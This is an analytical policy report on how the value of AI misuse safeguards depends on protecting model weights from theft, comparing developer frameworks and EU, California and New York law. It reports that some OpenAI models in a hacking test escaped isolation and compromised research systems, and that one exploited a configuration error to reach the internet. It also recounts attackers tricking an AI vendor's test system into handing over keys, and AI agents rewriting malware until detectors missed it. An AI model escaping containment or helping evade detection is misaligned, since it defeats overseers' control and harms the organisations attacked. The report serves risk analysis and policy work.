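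If p is 4%, the result over five years is 9.5%, or about one day in ten, which is within the range Anthropic accepted for jailbreaks. If p is 20%, the result is about 40%, or two to four times what Anthropic accepted. These values of p are only examples, but they show that the conclusion holds only if theft followed by public release is fairly unlikely, not just difficult for most attackers.

Even the 4% case is worse than it appears from the comparison. Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works one day in ten would have limited use. A stolen copy would work throughout the project and keep its full ability, whereas most of the jailbreaks Anthropic found seemed to make the model less capable.

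Anthropic also counts on noticing a widely available copy and shutting it down. This could work against a public website in a cooperative country, but probably not against files that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The attackers that ASL-3 does not cover are among the most likely to succeed. In 2025, Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks because it expected the model to add little to what those states could already do. In the Risk Report, Anthropic says it excludes state attackers and sophisticated insiders because stopping them would take more security than it has achieved. Both reasons may be true, but the second means that nobody should assume these attackers would fail. The conclusion about novices therefore holds only if these attackers choose not to steal the weights or keep any stolen copy from spreading.

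For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic relied on Opus 4.6 being too weak to provide enough help. It judged the risk to be low, with substantial uncertainty, and had not yet extended its classifiers to all the relevant uses. In a trial, experts' plans for reconstructing a difficult virus contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, above the minimum of 1.8 that Anthropic required to rule out a serious ability.

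Although this conclusion rests on the model's limited abilities, it still depends on weight security, because a skilled thief might be able to make the model more dangerous than the version Anthropic tested. Anthropic had deliberately removed some training data to limit the model's dangerous abilities, and it acknowledged that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo this with further training.

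## How do other developers and the law link safeguards to security?

Anthropic now recommends a single argument that covers both misuse of the product and theft of the weights. Most other large developers also want safeguards and weight security once a model crosses a capability threshold, but they check the two separately. Laws in California and New York mainly require developers to describe their security, while the European Union also requires them to protect the weights.

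### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) tracks three kinds of AI ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It focuses on severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. For self-improvement, security is the only requirement at the High level. OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on security by then, because it expects to need much stronger security at the Critical level.

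The security practices that OpenAI requires for High models include limiting staff to the access their jobs need, multifactor login, encryption, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring, simulated attacks and outside audits. Several of these also appear on RAND's lists, but OpenAI doesn't specify a RAND level. It says only that its practices should protect against "external and internal adversaries" and align with general security standards such as ISO 27001. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI has the controls, but the framework doesn't specify what class of attacker they have to stop.

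OpenAI had not yet written a standard for Critical models. Its framework instead requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the response to Critical capabilities an important part of the policy that OpenAI had not yet figured out.

The risk of weight theft could reduce the credit safeguards receive in OpenAI's Safeguards Report, which staff write before releasing a High-capability model. The report lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with security controls and safeguards, and assesses the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends whether to release the model, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. If the report included theft among the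 routes to harm, weak security would raise the remaining risk and could stop a release.

OpenAI's framework describes two main routes to harm, a malicious user and a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend). It handles security through a similar process with its own list of threats. The framework also adjusts capability tests to the access OpenAI expects people to have. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, testers should try training the model further, as an attacker could. Someone who stole the weights could do the same, but the framework does not call for this test on a model that OpenAI intends to keep on its servers.

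### How OpenAI applied the framework to Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company said it was adding encryption and other protections for the weights, isolated testing environments, and tighter limits on network access. It was also pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

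This delayed some of OpenAI's work. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, was also on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

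Weak security therefore slowed development, much as a gate would. But OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra, and outsiders had no written standard to compare its new controls with. In April 2025, the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but in the August post it still described the revision as future work.

Astra's safeguards earn a lot of credit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the ordinary product completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of an attack, while Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted security professionals, completed 92%. The ability is plainly in the weights, so a thief who removed the refusals would presumably get at least as much of it as those professionals do.

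The system card gives security much less space than misuse. In two paragraphs, OpenAI says it protects the weights with access controls, limits on outbound data, monitoring, and dedicated measures to detect anyone copying them out. It also mentions an insider-risk programme, and elsewhere says it encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. It doesn't name a security level, say which adversaries the controls are meant to stop, or give a figure for the limit on outbound data. For jailbreaks, by contrast, it reports refusal rates, red-teaming by four outside firms, and an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on a data-centre chip) for one part of its automated testing.

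When OpenAI explains how it designed Astra's safeguards, it names two main routes to harm: a malicious actor using the model, and the model taking unauthorised action itself. A thief would be a malicious actor, but the measures it then describes are refusals, classifiers, monitoring and account bans. The public card summarises a longer internal Safeguards Report, which may cover theft. The published case for releasing Astra includes s, the share of harm that the safeguards stop, but only a general assurance about q, the chance of theft.

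An incident in July 2026 has strongly influenced OpenAI's recent security work. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, some of the company's models were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Much of OpenAI's security work since then has gone into keeping models contained.

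OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has the same emphasis, describing protections during research, internal use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of its isolated environments. It paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Neither the document's headings nor EconoTimes' account mentions theft of the weights.

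Some measures that contain a model also protect its weights. A network that stops a model from getting out also makes it harder for a hacker to send out a terabyte of weights. But isolation aimed at models does little to stop a bribed employee with legitimate access, or to protect a spare copy on another server.

### Google DeepMind's separate mitigations

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. It divides the protections for a model that reaches one into security mitigations, which keep people from copying the weights out, and deployment mitigations, which keep users from getting dangerous help.

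It recommends a RAND level for each threshold:

| What the model can do | Recommended security |
| --- | --- |
| Significantly help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | About SL2 |
| Significantly help with high-impact cyberattacks | About SL2 |
| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a harmful scale | About SL2 |
| Speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates | About SL3 |
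| Fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google | About SL4 |

The highest security levels apply to models that could transform AI research. Models that could help with weapons get the same level as those that could manipulate people. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry follow a similar order.

Google DeepMind asks for a safety case for deployment. Staff develop safeguards, test them, and argue that they reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A governance body must find the argument adequate before the model becomes generally available. The security levels are recommendations, and no rule automatically blocks a model's release if its security falls below them. However, Google DeepMind says it may pause deployment or further development if it lacks adequate mitigations for a risk.

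Google DeepMind's adoption of some mitigations may also depend on whether other developers adopt them. It argues that these mitigations do much less good unless every developer with equally capable models uses them, so they are best read as recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic made much the same argument when it rewrote its policy in 2026. OpenAI's policy is narrower. It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

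A developer that assesses misuse and theft separately can pass both checks and still exceed the risk it meant to accept. In the earlier example, safeguards stop 95% of the harm and the chance of theft is 4%. Harm through the product is then 4.8% of what open access would cause, and harm through theft is 4%. If the developer accepts up to 5% from each, it passes both checks, but the total is 8.8%. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Google DeepMind's clearly makes anyone responsible for adding the two together.

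### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

The frameworks that these four companies published in 2025 differ in whether weak security can stop a release.

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework requires both safety and security measures once a model reaches a critical threshold in weapons, hacking or automated AI research. If the two together can't adequately reduce the risk, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has added more. Amazon links the two because someone with unauthorised access to the weights or guardrails could remove the guardrails and use the dangerous ability. This comes closer than most policies to making security a condition for relying on safeguards, but the condition is hard to check because Amazon doesn't say which attackers its security measures must stop.

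Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework says a model must be secured before anyone can use it safely. Every model that might be dangerous gets baseline protection, and a high-risk model needs security against most cybercrime groups and insiders. For critical risks, Microsoft expects to need measures such as tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on outbound data, but it admits that the necessary practices need more work. It promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. Weak security could therefore block a release, although Microsoft does not specifically name it as a reason.

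Meta's Frontier AI Framework differs in using security mainly to protect models that Meta is holding back. If a model poses a high risk, Meta does not release it. Instead, it limits access to a core research team, protects the model against hacking and theft, and works to reduce the risk to moderate. If the risk is critical, Meta stops development. Once mitigations have reduced the risk to moderate, Meta can release the model, and the framework does not require a separate security test first. This suited a company that often published its weights, since theft hardly matters for weights that anyone can download. It is less suitable for a hosted model whose risk is moderate only because of classifiers on Meta's servers.

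xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, has the simplest statement of the four. The company says that its security is sufficient to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. It judges safeguards separately, aiming for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 requests that they should refuse. The framework does not say what happens to a release if the security claim turns out to be wrong, so on paper, weak security changes nothing.

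None of the four gives safeguards less credit as theft becomes more likely. Those that count security at all treat it as a test that a model either passes or fails.

### The developers compared

The dates are for the versions described here. The Anthropic row covers the company's own plan for models that could help novices make known weapons.

| Developer | Trigger | Security standard | Named adversary | If security falls short |
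| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Most attackers, but not targeted state operations or sophisticated insiders | No automatic consequence; a Risk Report must compare protections with recommendations |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | High ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | A list of required practices | External and internal adversaries in general | No specific step stated |
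| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Critical ability in any of the same areas | Not yet specified | None | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a standard |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A Critical Capability Level | About SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the threshold | Those that RAND assigns to each level | May hold deployment or development; no automatic block |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | High or critical risk in weapons, hacking or autonomy | Stronger controls at each level | At high risk, most cybercrime groups and insiders | Pause if Microsoft can't sufficiently mitigate the risk |
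| Meta (February 2025) | High or critical risk of a catastrophic outcome | Protection against hacking and theft | None | No separate consequence for release |
| Amazon (February 2025) | A critical threshold in weapons, hacking or AI research | Measures against unauthorised access to weights and guardrails | Malicious actors in general | No deployment until measures are adequate |
| xAI (August 2025) | None; a general claim | Enough to prevent theft of critical model information | A motivated non-state actor | None stated |

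Only Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale for its own models, and it does so as a recommendation. The other descriptions are hard to rank. For example, a "motivated non-state actor" could be one skilled hacker or a large criminal group, and RAND would put those at different levels.

### The European Union's duty to protect weights

The companies set these policies for themselves, but the EU's AI Act legally requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for each model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs to this group. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including with fines, in August 2026.

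The Act leaves "adequate" undefined. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that its security is adequate under the Act.

Under the sixth commitment in the chapter, a company that signs agrees to protect its models for their whole life, so that the risks from theft and unauthorised access or release remain acceptable. It first sets a security goal naming the adversaries it intends to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The company must also consider other adversaries it expects, given what its models can do now and may be able to do later. The Code does not specify a RAND level or automatically require protection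 against states.

An appendix lists the controls. A company should keep track of every copy of the weights, encrypt them in storage and in transit, limit which people and programs can read them, check for insider threats, and have outsiders test its defences. It may replace a control with another that achieves the same objective, and it may phase the controls in as a model becomes more capable. The list is more specific than anything in the US laws, and much of it resembles RAND's list for SL3.

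The commitment in the Code exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little that was not already public. The exemption covers more models as open-weight models improve. If open-weight models lag less than a year behind the leading closed models, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, the commitment could stop covering a closed model within about a year of its release. The duty in the Act has no such exemption.

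The Code also comes closest to linking security with safeguard credit. Under a separate commitment, a company decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and must then judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is within that level. It must leave a safety margin for uncertainty about how well its mitigations work, including the possibility that someone gets around or disables them. If the risk is too high, the company should not proceed until it has reduced the risk.

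These rules require a company to count the risk from theft when it decides whether to release a model. A company with excellent classifiers and poor security should fail this test. In the two-route model, the requirement is a limit on the total remaining harm, 1 − s(1 − q). But the company chooses its own limit, names its own adversaries and makes its own estimates, and the Code has no rule that safeguards count for less when security is weak. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how closely the Commission examines the company's argument.

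A company must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the copying of its weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of becoming aware of it. This duty applies even if no one has used the stolen model.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses cybersecurity practices to keep insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights". The phrase presumably covers the weights of models offered as hosted products, since their developers have released access to the model but not the weights.

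The law requires developers to disclose their security plans but sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could publish modest plans and still comply. But the developer has to follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For example, a company would break the law if it promised two-person approval for access to the weights and then dropped the practice without changing its framework.

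SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. This is a serious gap because a thief may keep a stolen model for months before using it, or pass it to others, and the developer would not have to tell the state in the meantime under this definition. By the time someone is hurt, it may be too late to limit the model's further spread.

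SB 53 requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they review the adequacy of their mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it doesn't require them to consider theft of the model's weights in that review. A framework can therefore give safeguards full credit in one part while describing weak security in another.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of their weights, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's SB 53. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have made the theft or escape of weights reportable if it showed an increased risk of such harm, even if no one had been hurt. Governor Kathy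 Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the Act close to SB 53.

| Rule | Must the developer secure the weights? | Must it describe its security? | Must it report theft? | Does safeguard credit depend on security? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, to an adequate level | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, within 5 days under the Code | Indirectly, through the limit on overall risk |
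| California's SB 53 | Only as its own framework promises | Yes, publicly | Within 15 days, if it results in death or injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only as its own framework promises | Yes, publicly | Within 72 hours, if it counts as a safety incident | No |

A developer can address several of these laws with one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on managing security risk and on identifying and reporting critical incidents. OpenAI (2026) said that the framework shows how its practices fit both SB 53 and the EU Code, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The laws have therefore mostly added publication and reporting to a process in which OpenAI still sets the standard.

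### Proposals for new legislation

Developers have asked for more than the US laws require. In its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals mainly for the US federal government, Anthropic (2026) writes that a model may be safe to release but is "not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied".

Anthropic proposes requiring large developers to maintain a security programme that covers the weights, the systems that train and run models, access by trusted partners, and internal development. The programme would have to withstand attacks by both outsiders and insiders, and its strength would depend on how bad a theft would be. Neither California nor New York directly imposes such a duty to secure the weights. The proposals do not specify a RAND level or how much protection a given model needs.

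The disclosure duties are more detailed. A developer would describe its programme publicly in general terms and give a government agency the full documentation on request. It would regularly test its own defences, including against insiders, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness it had found and whether it had fixed them. Outside evaluators and partners with access to less protected versions of a model, including the helpful-only versions most convenient for a thief, would have to secure that access too.

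Anthropic would also close the gap in California's reporting rule by counting any unauthorised copying of the weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone has been hurt. A developer would have 15 days from discovering the copying to tell the agency, while the EU Code allows five. A thief could spread a copy widely in 15 days, so the shorter deadline seems better if the aim is to let governments help contain the damage.

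The link to safeguard credit is weaker than the opening statement suggests. Anthropic would have developers publish an assessment every six months of the risk that remains after their mitigations, and an independent evaluator would review it. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk to include harm from storing or deploying a model, so the assessment could include theft. But Anthropic does not tell developers to combine the risks from storage and deployment, or to give their safeguards less credit if the weights are poorly protected.

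Anthropic also sets out options for letting an agency block or restrict dangerous models. Under one option, the agency could act, or ask a court to act, if a developer's reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the assessment found a significant catastrophic risk from models "as deployed". An inadequate security programme is not one of these grounds. The agency could act against a developer because its weights were easy to steal only if the risk assessment had counted theft, and the phrase "as deployed" might encourage an evaluator to assess only the product.

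In its paper on cyber defence, OpenAI makes a broader request. It asks governments to require developers, companies that run models for others, businesses that build on those models, and users to secure the systems they control. Including the companies that run models makes sense because they may also hold copies of the weights.

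## Do the security levels match the adversaries the safeguards are meant to stop?

Company policies and laws mostly leave developers to decide which thieves to guard against. That works if the security can stop the same people the safeguards are meant to stop. This is roughly true for known biological weapons. For hacking, however, some of the people already misusing hosted models work for states that could probably steal the weights.

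The comparison below assumes that a developer guards its weights at about SL3, the RAND level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below that level.

### Six adversaries

The biology classifiers are mainly meant to stop a lone novice who wants a known biological weapon. Such a person could not realistically break into a company with SL3 security. Running a stolen model would be easier, since $30,000 rents enough chips for nearly four weeks, and an account on somebody else's service might cost much less.

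The same classifiers are meant to stop terrorist groups. Anthropic notes that terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons, though rarely and with limited casualties. RAND counts even well-resourced terrorist organisations among the attackers that SL3 should stop. A rich group could afford the hardware but would still need someone else to steal the model.

Criminal gangs mostly want money, so the relevant safeguards are hacking classifiers, monitoring and bans. SL3 should keep most gangs out, and one recent case is mildly encouraging. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation that tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its access keys, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, aiming to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen ways in, and all failed. However, this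 was only one operation, and Anthropic describes an attempt to get access to the model, which is easier than copying its weights.

Anthropic's main concern for new biological weapons is a moderately resourced team of experts. Anthropic is thinking of secret weapons programmes, and says there is credible evidence that some exist. Biologists are not usually hackers, so such a team probably couldn't defeat SL3 alone, but a government could have an intelligence service help it.

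Classifiers and bans may not apply to an employee who runs the model internally. The main obstacles for such an employee are access rules and second-person approval, which are part of weight security. RAND designed SL3 to stop disgruntled employees, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover threats from anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. A company could therefore be close to SL3 in other respects without promising to stop the employees best placed to steal the weights.

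That leaves the intelligence services of capable states, which SL3 is not meant to stop.

| Adversary | Safeguards aimed at it | Could it steal weights guarded at about SL3? | Could it run them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lone novice | Biology and chemistry classifiers, jailbreak repairs, bans | No | For a few weeks on rented chips, or through someone else's service |
| Terrorist group | The same as for a novice | Very unlikely | Yes, if well funded |
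| Criminal gang | Hacking classifiers, monitoring, bans | Probably not | Yes, if well funded, and it could sell access |
| Expert team | Broader biology classifiers, vetting of customers | Probably not alone, but yes with a capable state's help | Yes |
| Malicious insider | Internal access rules and monitoring | Probably not, if the controls meet RAND's standard for insiders | Only with money or a partner |
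| State service | Hacking classifiers, monitoring, bans | Probably | Yes, on a large scale |

### Why SL3 might be enough for known weapons

For known biological weapons, the classifiers are meant to stop people who can't steal the weights. Most attackers who could steal them have little use for the model's help. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assumes that AI would not help well-resourced groups much with these weapons, because they could already make them.

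A state that stole a model would also have good reasons to keep it private. If it shared the copy, its rivals and domestic enemies could use it too, and a pandemic that someone started abroad with the model's help could reach its own population. The developer might also notice the copy, look for the intruder and cut off the state's route to later models. An intelligence service that had spent a year and $10 million getting into the company would be reluctant to risk losing that access.

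A novice's chance of obtaining stolen weights could therefore stay low even if a state's chance is high. If a state had a 50% chance of stealing a model and a 2% chance of then passing it on, the novice's chance by this route would be 1%. This reasoning may explain why Google DeepMind and Anthropic recommend relatively light security for models that could help with such weapons.

Mowshowitz doubts that the distinction between novices and well-resourced groups matters so much, since making a weapon much easier to build is dangerous even if the group could have built it anyway. That is a fair point about a small or struggling programme, but an established one probably benefits much less than a novice who could not otherwise start. A more serious problem is that the thief may be unable or unwilling to keep the copy private.

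### How a stolen copy could reach a novice

Secondary spread helps a novice only if several things happen. A capable thief has to steal a model that would give a novice significant help. The copy then has to spread beyond the thief, through a sale, publication, a leak or a second theft. Somebody has to remove the model's refusals and supply software to run it. Finally, people who want a weapon have to find the copy, afford it, and keep using it for the weeks or months their project takes.

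Suppose, purely for illustration, that over five years there is a 30% chance of theft. If a theft happens, there is a 10% chance that the copy gets out, then an 80% chance that somebody makes it usable, and then a 50% chance that it reaches a would-be attacker for long enough. The overall chance is

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2%

If safeguards stop 95% of the harm from the product, stolen copies become the larger danger once the overall chance that a copy is stolen and then gets out passes about 4.8%. At 1.2%, the product is still the larger danger. But if a stolen copy has a 50% chance of getting out, the overall chance rises to 6% and theft becomes the larger danger. The case for SL3 therefore depends heavily on how likely thieves are to keep the copy to themselves, which nobody can measure.

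A novice's chance of getting the weights also depends on how many thieves have a copy, because only one of them needs to leak it. If three intelligence services each held a copy and each had an independent 10% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 27%.

Criminals and governments that need money seem most likely to sell stolen weights. North Korea is the obvious example of such a government, since its state hackers are well known for stealing money. RAND cites an allegation that the country spends 10% to 20% of its military budget on cyber operations.

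An illegal market for access to AI models already exists. Anthropic describes criminals who steal customers' access keys and sell them through brokers to unauthorised resellers, who switch to new keys as the old ones run out. A gang with stolen weights could use the same channels, though buyers would have trouble knowing what they had bought. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details.

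Anthropic's reasoning about the sale of secret jailbreaks partly applies to stolen weights. In its February risk report, Anthropic considered it unlikely that a weapon-maker would get a jailbreak on the black market, partly because every other buyer would have to keep it secret from the company. Similarly, a thief who sold weights to a few trusted buyers would probably not reach novices, while a thief who sold them widely would attract attention. However, Anthropic can fix a jailbreak once it finds out, which it can't do for stolen weights.

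### What the precedents show

States have lost control of dangerous software before. In 2017, WikiLeaks published details of the CIA's hacking tools, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. One of the NSA tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. About a month after its release, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and demanded payment, which the US government blamed on North Korea. In June, attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, which the US blamed on Russia's military. Both agencies specialise in keeping secrets, and RAND cites the two leaks as evidence that heavy spending on security does not prevent serious breaches.

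Leading AI models have leaked too, including Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. RAND cites both leaks and treats at least one as the permanent loss of a frontier model. Meta had already shared LLaMA with approved researchers, and Mistral had given its model to early customers, so neither leak required a hacker to defeat strong security. They better illustrate what can happen after a thief shares a copy with colleagues or partners.

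In some ways a stolen model would be easier to contain than a hacking tool. To use a hacking tool, a spy service often has to send it to the target's computer, where the target may find and copy it. The service can use a model while keeping the weights on its own servers. A model of more than a terabyte is also harder to pass around than a small program, although it fits on a portable drive. The skilled hackers behind WannaCry could use EternalBlue almost immediately, whereas a novice with a stolen model would still have months of laboratory work to do.

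But the damage from a leaked model could be harder to limit. Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, so anyone who had installed the patch was protected from that attack. Anthropic gives biological weapons high priority partly because robust defences are harder to build against them than against hacking.

The 2017 leaks show that a competent state can lose control of a stolen model, but not how often this would happen, because nobody knows how many other secret tools the agencies kept safe. No theft of frontier weights had been confirmed by the end of 2025, which is slightly better evidence that stolen weights haven't spread than that none were stolen. RAND's experts said the public never learned of the vast majority of the top-priority state attacks they knew about, but a copy that novices could easily find would be hard to keep secret.

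### Where the match is weakest

#### New biological weapons

The argument that capable thieves would gain little from stealing a model does not hold for new weapons. Anthropic compares the help a sufficiently capable model could give to that of a team of world-class experts. A state programme that stole such a model could become more dangerous without sharing it with anyone.

Mowshowitz reports that in August Anthropic estimated this risk at between one in 20,000 and one in 50 per decade. Anthropic put the chance that any one threat actor attempts such a project at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon or accidentally releases it at 5% to 20% per decade. Together, these figures imply the overall range if there are about ten threat actors. Mowshowitz thinks even the high end may be too low, partly because Anthropic cites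 evidence of secret programmes, which suggests that some attempts are already under way.

These figures give a rough idea of how much theft could add to the risk. Suppose a stolen model doubled a programme's chance of success. The high estimate would rise from 2% to 2.2% per decade if one of the ten programmes had the model, and to 4% if all ten did. Even an increase of 0.2 percentage points matters, because the event would be far worse than COVID-19.

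For models that could help in this way, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4. A developer at SL3 would not meet that recommendation, even if its classifiers were excellent.

There is also some evidence that trained scientists already misuse hosted models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says that scientific researchers used Anthropic's models to develop biological weapons. The radio station WDBO describes the same findings more cautiously, as attempts at research that could have led to such weapons, including a request for help to make a virus more harmful. In both accounts, the users have more expertise than a novice. Their scientific training would not help them steal the weights, but they could do more with a leaked copy than a novice could.

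#### Hacking by states

Security levels and adversaries are most clearly mismatched for hacking, because states are already misusing hosted models and are also the most likely to steal model weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the misuse cases Anthropic published in September 2026 had ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

In one case, operators whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Their AI agents checked whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, rewrote it until none did. The operators stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including design details of a drone's vision system.

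Russia would gain little from help with known weapons, but AI can add to its hacking capacity even though it already has skilled hackers. These operators used AI to do work that would otherwise have taken more people. An intelligence service that can automate this work can attack more targets, even if it learns nothing new.

Anthropic could ban these accounts and share what it had learned. It could have done neither if the operators had been using a stolen copy, and they would probably have had a better model. Every hacking case Anthropic described involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. It found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. Fortune (2026) describes fears that hostile states could use a model like Mythos to attack banks, power grids, hospitals and water systems, though some researchers question how much it would add to what smaller open models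 can do.

Yet developers' written security targets are especially weak for models with strong hacking abilities. Google DeepMind recommends only about SL2 for models that could significantly help with high-impact cyberattacks, and OpenAI does not say which attackers its security for such models must stop. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so Mythos's hacking ability alone would not trigger a recommended security level. Mythos does get ASL-3 protection because of its biology skills, but that standard does not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company.

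#### Automated AI research

Assuming that a state would keep a stolen model to itself does not reduce the danger of that state gaining a decisive lead. Anthropic, as quoted by Mowshowitz, worries that an authoritarian government could use AI to build a "self-reinforcing lead" and turn it into a sudden advantage in war and surveillance. In the most extreme case Anthropic considers, AI that improves AI produces the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale within a year.

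Product safeguards do little about this. A classifier can recognise a request for a pathogen, but AI research looks much like ordinary programming, which developers want customers to use their models for. Anthropic's older policy reflected this by requiring stronger security for models that could automate research, without setting a matching deployment standard. Almost all the protection against a hostile state therefore has to come from weight security, and SL3 isn't designed to stop one.

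A thief would also need a great many chips to run thousands of automated researchers and train their successors. This requirement rules out terrorists and most criminals, and would slow a state with limited computing power. It would not stop a state that already had large data centres.

It may be hard to tell when a model becomes valuable enough for such a theft. In August, Anthropic reported that its internal Model 2 could diagnose 62.8% of a set of difficult problems from its past work. It thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. But Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A developer that waits for a clear result before upgrading its security could start too late, since the most demanding controls take years to build.

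### What happens when thieves have AI too

AI has made RAND's 2024 classes of attacker less reliable. Anthropic says that how sophisticated an attack looks no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. One French-speaking activist, working alone with stolen access keys, used Claude to exploit an undocumented weakness in the website software WordPress and broke into at least four sites. In a separate attack, the activist took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

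A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, went further. It used AI agents to search the software of network equipment for unknown flaws, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group also confirmed several flaws in a major security product in its own test laboratory. In 2024, RAND estimated that a crime syndicate had a 60% to 80% chance of finding and using an unknown flaw in a single operation, and a professional opportunist 20% to 40%. For this kind of attack, a small group with AI now looks more like the syndicate than the opportunist.

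These cases don't show that everyone has moved up a whole level. Anthropic chose them because they were unusual, and at least one of the students had worked at a security company. Finding a flaw in a piece of network equipment is only one step towards stealing weights. AI helps less with getting an accomplice hired or entering a data centre, which RAND considered hard even for syndicates. AI is therefore likely to help attackers most against companies that rely mainly on software defences.

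The change matters most for criminal gangs. If AI let a gang match the software attacks of a state's standard operation, SL3 would no longer reliably stop it. Unlike most states, the gang would have an obvious reason to sell the weights it stole. A novice's chance of getting a copy could then rise considerably even if no state became more careless.

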